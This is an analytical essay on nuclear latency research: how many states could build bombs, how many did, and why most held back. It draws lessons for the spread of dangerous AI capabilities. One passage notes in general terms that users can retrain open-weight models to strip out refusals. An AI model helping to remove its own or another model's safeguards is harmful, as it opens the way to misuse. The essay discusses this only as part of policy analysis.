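# Does Widely Available Dangerous Capability Get Used? Nuclear Latency Research and Its Lessons for AI

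## What nuclear latency is, and what counts as use

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Political scientists study it because many more states have acquired this capacity than have built the weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It estimates that they had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

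That record is of new interest because companies now sell, and in some cases give away, AI models that can help with cyberattacks and perhaps with biological weapons. Whether it supports the hope that dangerous capability will mostly go unused depends on what held the capable states back. One possible reason is a physical obstacle, since a bomb needs a material that is very hard to make.

### The material and the design

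The material must be fissile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines as able to sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Bomb makers use two such materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Uranium from a mine contains only about 0.7% of the useful isotope, uranium-235, according to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*; almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to over 90% for a typical weapon. This is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Plants now usually do this by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges.

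Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment because it separates different elements by well-established methods, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. An enrichment or reprocessing capability is the usual marker of latency in datasets, but it is an ambiguous one because both processes also have civilian uses, in making or recycling reactor fuel.

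Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, shows how much harder it is to produce fissile material than to design a bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the money went on plants for producing fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A single enrichment plant, K-25 in Tennessee, cost $512 million in the dollars of the day, compared with $74 million for Los Alamos, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. These sums overstate what a later state would have to pay, because the Americans built plants for several methods at once, but they still give a fair idea of the proportions.

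In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without any classified information. A third joined them, and one of the original two later left. They could use the laboratory's computers, but had to communicate with their overseers in writing so that the overseers' reactions wouldn't give them hints. After about three person-years of work they had a design for a plutonium implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core. One of them later recalled being told that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The plutonium would have been the expensive part. The National Security Archive quotes the project's estimate of about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, then $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

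This "Nth Country Experiment" is good evidence that secrecy about the design could not keep the bomb from a capable state. It is weak evidence about how hard the bomb would have been to build, because nobody built the device. It also does not show that anyone can design a bomb, although it is sometimes read that way. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, a problem later writers describe as one of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by practice and from one another. The difference between designing a bomb and building one matters for AI, because an AI model can supply knowledge but not plutonium.

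### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Specialists disagree on what to call a state that could build a bomb but has not. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor is near the bottom. A country near the top has large enrichment or reprocessing plants, missiles that could carry a warhead, and expertise in the explosives a bomb requires. Latency in this sense measures capability, regardless of intent. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton 2026) reserves the term for capacity that builds up as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, without anyone in government planning for a weapons option.

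Both works use "hedging" to mean deliberate latency, in which a state builds up or keeps the option to make a weapon while holding back from making one. Brewer also calls this "latency with intent", a phrase from Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran.

The choice between these definitions changes what needs explaining. Japan has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably build a weapon within months, though there is little public evidence that it has active plans for one. Japan is highly latent in Brewer's sense, which an analyst can establish from its plants and skills. To apply the narrower definition, the analyst must also judge what Japanese officials want, which outsiders cannot see and the officials themselves may disagree about. The narrower definition also partly answers in advance the question of why latent states have no weapons,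 because it counts a state as latent only if it has no plan for a weapons option. The broad sense is better for asking how often capability turns into use, because it makes no assumption about motives.

A threshold state could build its first nuclear device within months of deciding to. Levite and Dalton put the time at roughly three to six months. They also require that the state intend to reach that position and have some idea of how to exploit it politically, so Japan seems to meet their time requirement but not the one for intent. Brewer notes that no agreed definition exists and uses "threshold" as shorthand for a high level of latency. A state that has already made the cores and components is past the threshold, even if it has never assembled them. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from a usable bomb.

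"Breakout time" is the most confusing of these terms because it can mean the time needed to produce either the material for a weapon or the weapon itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* notes that people often use "breakout" to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, conservatively sets the amount needed at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. When the US secretary of state said in July 2024 that Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks, the figure made sense only as the time needed to produce the material. According to an older Congressional Research Service paper, American estimates of the time to a weapon also include the remaining steps needed to make a device fit for a test explosion. A state can therefore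 be several months from having a weapon even if it could produce enough uranium for one in two weeks.

Analysts tend to quote the time a government would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, because material is comparatively easy to observe and count. But this estimate and the estimate for a finished weapon both assume that the government works openly and without interruption. A government working in secret would probably need longer, though any estimate of how much longer is close to a guess.

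### What the treaty requires and permits

The main legal barrier is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, and it prohibits all other members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. In exchange, those other members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Members without weapons must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that their declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements, of which 144 also had an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access. Yet the treaty does not limit enrichment or define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon, and inspectors have no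 mandate to examine warhead design or missiles. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can reach the threshold while complying with the rules, and that the negotiators knew this, because some governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept the option of building it later. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In practice, inspection also depends on the state's consent. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under threat of American attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

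### The AI side of the comparison

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text, computer code and other data. It can answer questions, write software and, when a user connects it to other programs, carry out long tasks by itself. It stores what it learns as numbers, called parameters or weights, in a very large file. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing.

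Control of the model depends on who holds that file. With a hosted model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the file stays on servers the developer controls, and users send requests to those servers. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models. The developer cannot take back the downloaded copies or see how people use them, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

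Nuclear technology has no close equivalent to a published AI model. A training run resembles an enrichment plant in that few can afford either. But every bomb needs its own fissile core, and the plant that made the core stays in one place, where inspectors or bombers may find it. Any number of people can use a published model, so control over hosted models limits access to a capability only until models with the same capability can be downloaded. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models anyone can run.

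Two abilities cause most of the concern. One is finding weaknesses in software and writing code that exploits them. The other is explaining, planning and troubleshooting the laboratory work needed to produce a dangerous pathogen. Both have ordinary professional uses, since security engineers must find flaws in order to repair them and vaccine researchers must grow viruses. A model can in principle do most of a cyberattack, because the attack is made largely of code and commands. But someone who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain material and equipment and work with them by hand, where tacit knowledge may matter as much as it did at Los Alamos.

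In either field, the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much access to an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they already had. For example, a model provides no uplift if it only repeats the contents of a textbook the person already owns.

### Four steps of use

An actor can stop at several points, so "Does it get used?" is too coarse a question. The table distinguishes four of them. Its nuclear cases are historical, and all but the last come from Levite and Dalton. The AI column follows one imaginary criminal gang.

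| Step | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the means | Japan gains the ability to reprocess plutonium | The gang downloads an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws |
| Making the weapon or attack tool | South Africa secretly builds a handful of bombs | With the model's help, the gang writes code that can break into a hospital's network |
| Drawing leverage from it | Sweden explores a bomb in the 1950s and gains civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit American promise of protection | The gang demands money from the hospital in return for leaving it alone |
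| Carrying out an attack | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The gang locks the hospital's files |

Actors do not always take these steps in order. Sweden gained its leverage without ever making a weapon. Latent deterrence likewise uses the prospect of a future weapon to discourage an adversary. Ransomware criminals often lock the files before they ask for money. Separating the steps is still useful because an explanation that fits one step can fail at the next. The cost of an enrichment plant may explain why a state never acquired the means to build a bomb, but it doesn't explain why a state that has bombs doesn't use them.

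Restraint here means not taking the next step despite being able to, whether by choice or under pressure. Among the states that went on to seek weapons, Levite and Dalton class Iraq and, so far, Iran as "halted". A government whose plants are in ruins should not count as showing restraint at a step it can no longer take.

The conversion rate is the share of capable actors that go on to the next step. A low rate is less reassuring when there are more capable actors. If one in thirty capable states eventually attacks, then thirty such states produce one attacker. If a hundred million people have a capable model and one in a million of them attacks, there are a hundred attackers, even though the rate is far lower. Many of those hundred attacks might be weak, and none need resemble a nuclear strike, so we can't tell from the number of attackers alone which case is more dangerous. But a low conversion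 rate among states is not enough reason to expect few attacks with a technology that anyone can download.

The kind of actor matters as well as the number of actors. Most of the nuclear evidence is about states, which have territory that an enemy can strike and allies they can lose. Firms hardly appear in that evidence as independent actors, since governments owned or closely supervised the sensitive plants. In AI, a firm usually has a new capability first, and it decides who else can take the first step by hosting the model, publishing it or withholding it. The nuclear record contains almost nothing on small groups because they couldn't get the material, so the evidence on them has to come from chemical and biological weapons.

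For each of these actors, the evidence has to show at which step those with the capability stop, and why. If states stopped because plants are expensive and enemies can bomb them, we learn little about a person with a laptop. If most actors who could do great harm don't want to, the finding may apply much better to AI, though the exceptions could still be numerous among millions of users.

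## How many states could build the bomb, and how many did

States that have taken the first two steps, acquiring the means and making the weapon, are the easiest to count. Trade journals and inspection records contain evidence of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a state that has built a bomb has usually tested it or let it become known. Researchers disagree about what share of the states that acquired the means went on to make the weapon, mostly because they disagree about which states belong in each count.

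### Counting the plants

Researchers used to count latent states indirectly. In 1984 Stephen Meyer scored countries on ten indicators, such as steel production, nitric acid output and the number of chemical engineers, using proxies where data were missing. A country that had run a research reactor for three years was counted as having nuclear engineers, and one that assembled cars, radios or televisions was counted as having specialists in explosives and electronics. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney, 2019), a Duke University undergraduate thesis that reviews these attempts, reports that Meyer counted 34 capable states for 1982. Richard Stoll then assumed that any country could buy uranium on the world market after 1970, and counted 48 for 1992. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

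The political scientist Scott Sagan attributed such results to political scientists ignoring the technical facts that determine how quickly a state can get a bomb, and to engineers ignoring the politics.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, looked for the plants themselves. They started with the 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was unlikely to be able to enrich uranium. They then searched trade journals, IAEA lists and other open sources country by country. They included a plant only if it had at least two independent sources, and most had five or more. Before ruling a country out, they sought at least five sources indicating that it had never pursued such a plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. A later release, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), has 253 plants. Fuhrmann's book *Influence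 Without Arms* (2024), which draws on further years of work with nuclear engineers, puts the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries.

The team coded each plant's dates of construction and operation, its technology and its size. "Laboratory" plants test a process, "pilot" plants are precursors of industrial ones, and "commercial" plants operate at industrial scale. The team also recorded whether a plant had a military purpose, foreign help or international safeguards, and whether the state had started it in secret. About 60% of the plants had military applications, and 21 of the 31 countries built at least one in secret.

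The dataset stops in 2012 and may miss plants that are still secret. More countries are now considering enriching their own uranium, according to a January commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and a US ban on Russian enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028.

### The conversion rate

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them today and South Africa, which dismantled its own. Ten out of 33 is 30%. The rate hardly changes with the 31 countries of the 2015 article (32%), or with the 32 that appear both in McKinney's table of the data and in Whitlark and Mehta (2019), *Hedging Our Bets* (31%). Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, count thirteen states as "once or currently armed", which would raise the rate to 42% of 31. The extra three are presumably Belarus,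 Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed and gave them up. The count of ten excludes them because they didn't build any weapons.

The definition of "capable" matters far more.

| Test of capability | States that met it | Built weapons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at least one research reactor | 69 | 10 | 14% |
| Had an enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size | 33 | 10 | 30% |
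| Had a plant of at least pilot scale | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Could make enough material for at least one bomb | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The third row comes from McKinney's table, and the last from a distinction in Fuhrmann's book, which Lodgaard summarises in a review for the *Journal of Peace Research*. Thirteen countries reached only partial latency, the ability to produce grams of fissile material in a laboratory. Ten more could produce enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and another ten built nuclear weapons.

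The claim that most capable states held back is true only if "capable" is defined loosely. There is a good case for excluding states that worked only at laboratory scale, since nobody can make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium. But some of those states may have stayed at that scale because they didn't want a bomb, and a strict test doesn't count that restraint. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that an engineering study requiring large-scale production plants even left out South Africa, which had built bombs. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looks at a broader group, states with nuclear energy programmes, most of which never had a plant that could make bomb material.

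One of the ten states that built the weapon has used it in war, which is 3% of the 33.

The rate has also fallen over time. McKinney's table gives the year in which each of 32 states first had a working plant.

| First working plant | States | Later built weapons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 1960s | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 1970s | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 1980 to 2012 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

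The groups are so small that this apparent steady decline could be due to chance. If every state had the same 31% chance of arming, a group of five would contain no nuclear power about 15% of the time. The late starters also had fewer years to build a bomb, and one of them, Iraq, lost its programme to the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

A fairer comparison allows for how long each state had the option. Added up across states, the periods in McKinney's table come to roughly 600 years with a working plant and no bomb. Ten states built a bomb in that time, a risk of about 1.7% per state per year. Before 1970, six did so in about 120 of those years, or 5% a year; from 1970 on, four did so in about 480, or less than 1% a year. Part of the fall comes from a change in who had the technology, since many of the later years belong to states like Germany and the Netherlands, which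 ran plants for decades to make reactor fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, therefore can't account for the whole fall.

Many states also gave the technology up. Of the 22 latent states in the table that never built a bomb, 14 had no working plant by 2012. Sweden's had closed in 1972, Italy's in 1990 and Libya's in 2003. Fewer states kept the means for decades and left them unused, as Japan has, though that is how people usually picture nuclear restraint.

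### Forecasts that failed

According to McKinney's table, four countries had run plants by 1960 without making a bomb. Canada ran a pilot-scale plant from 1944 to 1956, and Norway, Sweden and Yugoslavia had laboratory plants from 1954. In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, nevertheless wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker in nuclear security, quotes the line in *Asterisk* as an example of the belief that the barriers were technological and not political. Healey's rule was wrong by McKinney's table, but it was a fair summary of a very short record, since Canada was the only exception above laboratory scale.

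Kennedy's 1963 warning of up to 25 nuclear states drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by then, and India and South Africa followed. The list was respectable, as it included every state that has armed itself since the study except Pakistan and North Korea. But McNamara also expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five, and he wrongly predicted that many more countries would follow the first eight.

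The CIA at first took the risk of proliferation too lightly and later exaggerated it. It had expected only one country to cross the nuclear threshold between 1966 and 1976, but within a year of India's 1974 test it listed ten candidates. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built weapons since that test, so at most three of the ten candidates went on to do so.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate. Most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. The best-known error in the other direction concerned the Soviet Union, which was racing for the bomb. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a weapon in mid-1953, but they tested one within months.

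The pessimists may have judged the danger correctly, because governments read their forecasts and acted on them. A forecast that prompts people to prevent what it predicts will look wrong afterwards. Robichaud describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, expecting a wave of new nuclear states, worked together on the treaty, and how exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules after India's test. Pelopidas (2011) is more critical, arguing in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that American proliferation experts have kept up a biased reading of nuclear history that narrows the policies governments consider. Both accounts may be right, and the forecasts' track record can't distinguish between them.

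### Models of who builds

If capability alone is a poor guide, perhaps other facts about a state predict what it will do. The standard tool for testing this is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not taken it before. Each state in each year is one observation, and the state leaves the data once it has taken the step. In a common version, where *h* is that yearly chance,

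log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *f*(*t*)

The *x*'s are circumstances such as wealth or a military rivalry, and *f*(*t*) allows the risk to change over time. Raising *x*₁ by one multiplies the odds of taking the step by *e* to the power *b*₁.

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way applied hazard models to nuclear proliferation in 2004, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*. They studied separately which states seriously explored a weapon, which started a programme and which acquired a bomb. The risk of proliferation was higher for states with an enduring rivalry or frequent military disputes, and lower for states with a great-power ally or an economy open to trade. It also rose with economic development, at least up to a point. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used a related yearly model to study which states had a weapons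 programme and which had the weapon. Security threats helped to predict both. Technical capability also helped to predict programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict possession of the weapon. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, though Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had slowed proliferation worldwide.

McKinney's thesis uses the same kind of model for an earlier step, acquiring a plant at all, and shows how fragile such estimates can be. In one version, a nuclear-armed neighbour has a coefficient of 0.98, which multiplies a state's odds of acquiring a laboratory plant in a given year by about 2.7. McKinney then replaces one of the other variables, whether a neighbour has a laboratory plant, with whether a neighbour has a commercial one. The coefficient for an armed neighbour falls to 0.27, with a standard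 error of 0.63, so it is no longer distinguishable from zero. The model has 5,840 observations, but a state acquires a plant in at most a few dozen of them, and the model uses thirteen variables to explain those few.

Treaty membership has a much larger coefficient, −2.96 for a pilot-scale plant, which would cut the odds by about 95%. But a government that doesn't want such a plant gives up little by signing, so the coefficient reflects both the treaty's effect and what its members already intended. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that studies of the treaty's effect have reached varied results and examines whether data like these could ever identify that effect.

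A more basic problem, which Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan raised in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), is that the results depend on how researchers code ambiguous cases. India, for example, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but the Jo and Gartzke data in McKinney's thesis date its weapons from 1988. A hazard model links the bomb to the state's circumstances in the year it appeared. Changing that year from 1974 to 1988 changes what the model records for India's wealth, its disputes and the status of Pakistan's programme, and India accounts for a tenth of all acquisitions.

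Meanwhile researchers have kept proposing new variables. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, for example, add whether a country's leader had once been a rebel. With so few cases, many different stories will fit. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, put 31 of the proposed variables through three tests:

- Extreme bounds analysis runs a model with many different combinations of the other variables and checks whether the result for one of them survives.
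- Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and uses it to predict the rest.
- Random forests combine the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

Most of the variables did not explain the pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concluded that the findings in this literature are more tentative than scholars usually think. Rivalries and alliances may still matter. Bell accepts that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a factor has no effect, and rare events are hard to predict even for someone who understands their causes. A forecaster who predicted every year that each latent state would not build the bomb that year would have been right about 98% of the time, but wrong in every case where a state did build it.

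### Who gets into the count

The most serious problem with the 30% is selection bias. States that want a bomb seek out the technology, so latent states are not a representative sample of all states. Whitlark and Mehta report that only five of the 32 latent states (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme. Seventeen had one at some point but didn't get the bomb, and ten got it. Their statistical analysis also found that alliances, rivalries and economic capacity drove states towards latency, while energy needs generally did not.

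The figure of seventeen is probably too high. By elimination, it must include Japan, whose aims Whitlark and Mehta themselves describe as purely civilian today. Fuhrmann and Tkach use a narrower measure, by which 22 of their 31 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing at least partly for military purposes. But on either measure, a large majority of the states that could build a bomb had some interest in having one. If the 22 include all ten states that built one, as they should, then 45% of the interested states succeeded.

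Because of this selection, 30% is too high an estimate of how often a capability gets used when it reaches people who never sought it. If enrichment plants had also appeared in a hundred countries with no interest in weapons, the rate would have dropped from 10 in 33 to 10 in 133, or under 8%. There would still have been ten nuclear powers, and no government would have been any more restrained. General-purpose AI models spread in a similar way, because someone who downloads one to write software also gets whatever dangerous abilities it has.

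Other biases make the 30% too low. The latent states made their decisions under pressure from allies, inspectors and sometimes airstrikes, and the rate would presumably have been higher without it. Some states never entered the count because others stopped them first. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, for example, and Syria is not among the 32. The counts don't show how large these effects are, or whether they outweigh the upward bias from the selection of interested states.

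The sample is also small. Even if the 33 states were independent draws from a larger population, ten of them building the bomb would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The true uncertainty is wider because the states weren't independent. The Soviet Union built its bomb in response to the American one, and Pakistan in response to India's.

The counts are still enough to refute Healey's rule. Ten states could make the material for a bomb and never built one, so capability alone does not lead to the weapon. A dataset of plants doesn't record what each government wanted and feared, so it can't show how much of their restraint was choice and how much was pressure.

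## Why capable states stopped: case histories

Using archives, memoirs and interviews, historians can often work out what a government wanted and feared when it decided against the bomb. Political scientists have used the resulting histories to test rival explanations of nuclear restraint. They still disagree, partly because several explanations usually fit the same decision.

### The rival explanations

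Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, set out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a military threat, usually from a nuclear-armed rival, that it cannot meet otherwise. It holds back without such a threat, or if a nuclear-armed ally protects it. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want money and prestige for their laboratories, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who want votes. The state stops when those people lose power. In the norms model, leaders do what they believe a legitimate modern state does. Sagan compares weapons to flags, airlines and Olympic teams, which governments acquire partly because other modern states have them. A treaty that nearly every state has signed may make abstaining the more respectable choice.

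Sagan thought the security model was popular partly because of poor research methods. Scholars started from a nuclear decision and worked backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. They also relied on what leaders said about their motives, and leaders like to say they acted in the national interest.

India's first nuclear test is hard to explain as mainly a response to a military threat, as the security model would have it. China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, but India did not test its own until 1974, even though American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that it could do so within four or five years. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister heard about the test ten days beforehand and the foreign minister 48 hours beforehand, and nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect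 their war plans. Gandhi's government was facing riots, a recession and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan accepts that this evidence doesn't prove a domestic motive.

Later writers focused on particular causes. Etel Solingen, in a 1994 article and in the book *Nuclear Logics* (2007), linked nuclear choices to economic strategy. A bomb programme would endanger the foreign markets and loans that banks, exporters and finance officials need, so a government that depends on their support has reason to avoid one. Rulers who depend on protected industries have less to lose. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), asked how a norm could change leaders' behaviour. Some may stop wanting the bomb, while others still want it but give it up to avoid disapproval.

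In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans studied leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Those who definitely wanted the bomb were "oppositional nationalists", who saw their nation as naturally at odds with an outside enemy and at least its equal. Hymans argues that fear and pride together made the bomb seem an absolute necessity to them. Most leaders do not see their nation this way and are not much tempted, so Hymans finds it puzzling that any state has the bomb. In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) admired the work of both Hymans and Solingen but thought both scholars tended to overinterpret their evidence.

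In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Debs and Monteiro returned to security as an explanation and added opportunity. In their theory, a state wants the bomb only if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. It must also get through the years before the bomb is ready, when its enemies have strong reason to attack the programme. A strong state can deter such an attack by itself, but a weak state needs an ally's protection. If that ally is reliable, the weak state doesn't need a bomb. A weak state is therefore likely to succeed only if it has a powerful ally that protects it for now, will not promise reliable protection in future, and cannot credibly threaten to leave at once.

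Narang (2022), in *Seeking the Bomb*, examines how states pursue nuclear weapons rather than why they want them. Some sprint openly, some hide, some shelter behind a superpower, and others hedge. Narang counts Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil among the hedgers, and Taiwan among the hiders. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says the field has neglected states "that don't know if they want it yet". If many capable states were undecided, fairly modest pressures and inducements could have stopped them.

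### Sweden, Argentina and Brazil

Sweden had its own uranium, a reactor programme designed to use it and a strong arms industry. From 1954 it also had a laboratory plant for separating plutonium. That year the supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons, which the armed forces wanted for use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided. At the end of the 1950s they compromised: they barred researchers from developing a weapon but funded research on protection against nuclear attack, which involved some of the same physics. This left the decision open for years while support for a bomb fell. Officers began to worry that a weapons programme would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

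Sweden is probably the best example of a rich, capable and threatened state that chose to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The security model doesn't easily explain the timing, because the Soviet threat remained. Arguments within the government and the armed forces explain it fairly well. But Sweden also had a tacit American promise of protection, and we can't know what it would have done without it.

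Argentina and Brazil both had programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced weapons. American restrictions on nuclear exports slowed these programmes but also encouraged both countries to build their own enrichment plants in secret. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Neither had an obvious use for a bomb, as they had not fought each other since 1828. Debs and Monteiro quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The navy was working on enrichment at the time, officially for submarine reactors.

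Sagan points out that Argentina and Brazil moved from nuclear competition to cooperation as civilian governments replaced military ones. They did so even though Argentina had lost the Falklands War in 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power, which should have made Argentina try harder to get a bomb if threats drive nuclear decisions. Drawing on Solingen, Sagan attributes the move to cooperation to the banks and exporters that supported the new governments. The two presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear explosives. In 1991 the countries set up an agency through which inspectors from each check the other's plants. This helped because each country still wanted to be sure the other wasn't building a bomb, even when neither much wanted one itself.

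These two countries gave up little by showing restraint because they faced no serious threat. But they were no more threatened in the 1970s than in the 1980s, so the lack of a threat doesn't explain why they changed course when they did.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1980 and 1989 and stored them disassembled. According to Sagan, the government planned to announce that it had the bomb if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, and to test one over the ocean if necessary, hoping to shock the United States into intervening. It meant to use the weapons for leverage without carrying out an attack, although military planners also drew up lists of targets.

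President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. He said the weapons had been a response to Soviet expansion and the arrival of Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola from 1975, and were no longer necessary once a ceasefire in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War had removed the danger.

This account fits the start of the programme poorly, because the first decisions came before the Cuban intervention of October 1975. The minister of mines authorised the first research in 1971, officials tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and the prime minister approved building explosive devices later that year. South African scientists said that the original purpose had been peaceful explosions for mining. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that its designers had not consulted the air force.

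The dates are less decisive about why the programme ended. Sagan stresses that in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons. But the agreement on Namibia was reached in 1988, so one of the threats de Klerk cited was already receding. Better evidence for a domestic motive is that officials burned the programme's records and took the weapons apart before international inspectors could watch. Sagan infers that they feared the bombs would pass to the African National Congress, which was likely to win power. They may also have worried about white extremists. If Sagan is right, South Africa disarmed less because its government rejected nuclear weapons than because it distrusted the people who would control them next.

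### West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not rule out making them elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 its defence minister negotiated with France and Italy on joint production, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project. In the 1960s West Germany wanted a share in a NATO nuclear force and resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It signed the treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

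Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection alone was not enough, and that Washington may also have had to threaten to abandon West Germany militarily. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives the United States less credit and stresses how much difficulty it had curbing West German ambitions. The timing of the signature suggests that domestic politics played some part, since Willy Brandt's new government, which wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty about five weeks after taking office. American pressure probably made an independent bomb too dangerous for any West German government, but it took a change of government to get the treaty signed.

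The evidence of coercion is stronger for South Korea. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After American officials found out in 1974, they threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power reactor and warned that the wider relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

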